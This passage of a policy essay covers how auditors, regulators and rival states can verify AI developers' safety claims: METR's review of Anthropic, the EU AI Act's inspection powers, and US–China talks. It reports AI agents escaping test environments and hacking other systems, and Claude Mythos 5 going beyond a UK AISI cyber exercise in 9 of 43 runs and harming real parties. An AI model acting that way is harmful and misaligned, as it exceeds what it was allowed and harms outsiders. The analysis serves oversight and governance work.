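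The third party can also show when a public statement is true but unhelpful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

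A modular network would probably not have let Anthropic publish more. The dispute was over evidence of how quickly the company does research, and that evidence could also help a competitor do research faster.

### Who can trust the third party

An arrangement like this works only if everyone who needs the answer trusts the same people. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority beyond what Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges says METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants.

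METR's criticisms of Anthropic suggest that these ties have not silenced it. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. Anthropic could decline individual requests even during the autumn assessment, which Brinsa says gave METR more access than it had expected.

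A third party that knows several developers' secrets is an attractive target for thieves. METR's *Update on Security at METR* (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to public models in March 2026. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake, but failed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses. Evaluators who work on a developer's premises and equipment, as they now do at Anthropic, should have to store less of its confidential information elsewhere.

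Rivals may be unable to find an inspector they both trust. A Chinese developer would have good reason to distrust a Californian nonprofit that shares a building with employees of American AI companies, and an American developer would be unlikely to show the same files to an inspector from Beijing. If each side appointed its own inspector, the secrets would be about as exposed as if the rival had inspected the files itself. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for a trusted inspector, but only for claims that the developer can express as a computation. METR's estimate of research speed can't be proved this way because it drew on interviews and disputed judgements.

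### Different disclosures for different audiences

Information that is unsafe to publish need not stay inside the company. *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) makes a legal argument for deciding separately what to disclose, to whom and in what form. In a principal–agent problem, one party relies on another that knows more and has its own interests. The paper is about algorithms that make decisions about people. Organisations that use these algorithms often object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or let people game the system by adjusting their behaviour to get a good score they don't deserve. Cofone and Strandburg accept that these concerns can be real, but argue that they also conceal self-serving behaviour.

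Cofone and Strandburg propose to tell the difference by looking at the algorithm's accuracy and errors. An algorithm uses a proxy, something it can measure that stands in for what the decision is really about. If the algorithm's errors differ greatly between social groups, or fall mostly on one kind of outcome, their proposal would have the law presume that the organisation owes further disclosure unless the organisation shows otherwise. The disclosure could come in stages, cover only part of the system, go through an intermediary or vary with the audience.

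The same approach could apply to AI developers. Suppose a regulator compared a developer's past safety claims with what outsiders later found, and the mistakes nearly always made the models look safer than they were. The regulator could then presume that it should see the underlying evidence, while the public still saw only a summary. Modular design would also let the law require something between a summary and the whole model. For example, it could require the developer to show the virology module to the regulator without having to show it to anyone else.

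Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic in November for METR's unredacted assessment. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same title, replied that day that the case against publishing the assessment did not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December. Anthropic had justified the redactions on the grounds that the material could help other developers. The committee does not build AI models, so to apply that reason to it, Anthropic would have to argue that its members might leak the material.

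### What governments can test and demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act (2024) lets the Commission request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

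A regulator with these powers doesn't need a modular design to gain access. It might still prefer one, because a developer will find it harder to resist a demand for one module than for everything. The limits of the law may matter more. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such testing because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission could examine the version on sale, which lacks virology knowledge, but perhaps not a research version that has it.

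Government institutes also test models that developers lend them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute ran the model with internet access and without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

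The Institute learned this without inspecting any weights. One such run is enough to refute a claim that a model never attacks outsiders without permission. But a model that is able to do harm may do it during this kind of test. The Institute has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

### Agreements between states

The United States and China have so far discussed AI in terms that neither could check by looking at a model. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, President Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI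 arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury Secretary said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*).

An incident channel carries only what each side chooses to report, a weakness Fearon also found in diplomatic talk before wars. A promise of human control is hard to verify by any technical means because it concerns both what the system can do and what officers do with it.

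Researchers have proposed agreements that would be easier to verify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) surveys earlier ideas, including monitoring developers' use of computing power and checking training transcripts, which record how developers trained their models. It suggests that confidential computing, which relies on trusted hardware, may be highly applicable. It also warns that a proposal to certify whole countries' oversight of civilian AI would not withstand a major effort by a state to evade it.

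*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how one country could evaluate another's model without seeing the weights or revealing the test questions. In theory, trusted hardware nearly solves this problem for basic evaluations. But existing chips may not be secure enough against a state, which can spend far more than a company on breaking into them.

Developers often alter a model between its evaluation and its release, so the inspector may also want to know whether a new model is the old one with a few changes. A single hash of the whole model cannot show this, but separate commitments for the core and each module would at least show which parts had changed.

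The table applies these findings to the claims in the running example, and to the claim about research speed that METR examined.

| Claim | Auditor | Regulator | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can break into fully patched software | A test suffices | A test suffices | A demonstration suffices but may give away the attack |
| The model on sale lacks virology knowledge | A removable module would help, because the auditor can try to restore the knowledge in what remains | A removable module would help, and the regulator can demand access to the rest | A removable module would help if both sides trust the hardware that runs the test |
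| The model never breaks into computers without permission | Nothing available proves it, though tests can refute it or limit the likely failure rate | Nothing available proves it, though the regulator can investigate incidents | Nothing available proves it |
| Customers use the model that the auditor tested | A proof or trusted hardware suffices | A proof or trusted hardware suffices | A proof suffices, at a high computing cost |
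| AI is speeding up the developer's research | Access to staff and records allows a rough estimate | The same access would allow one, if the law covers research | Nothing available works, because the evidence is itself the secret |
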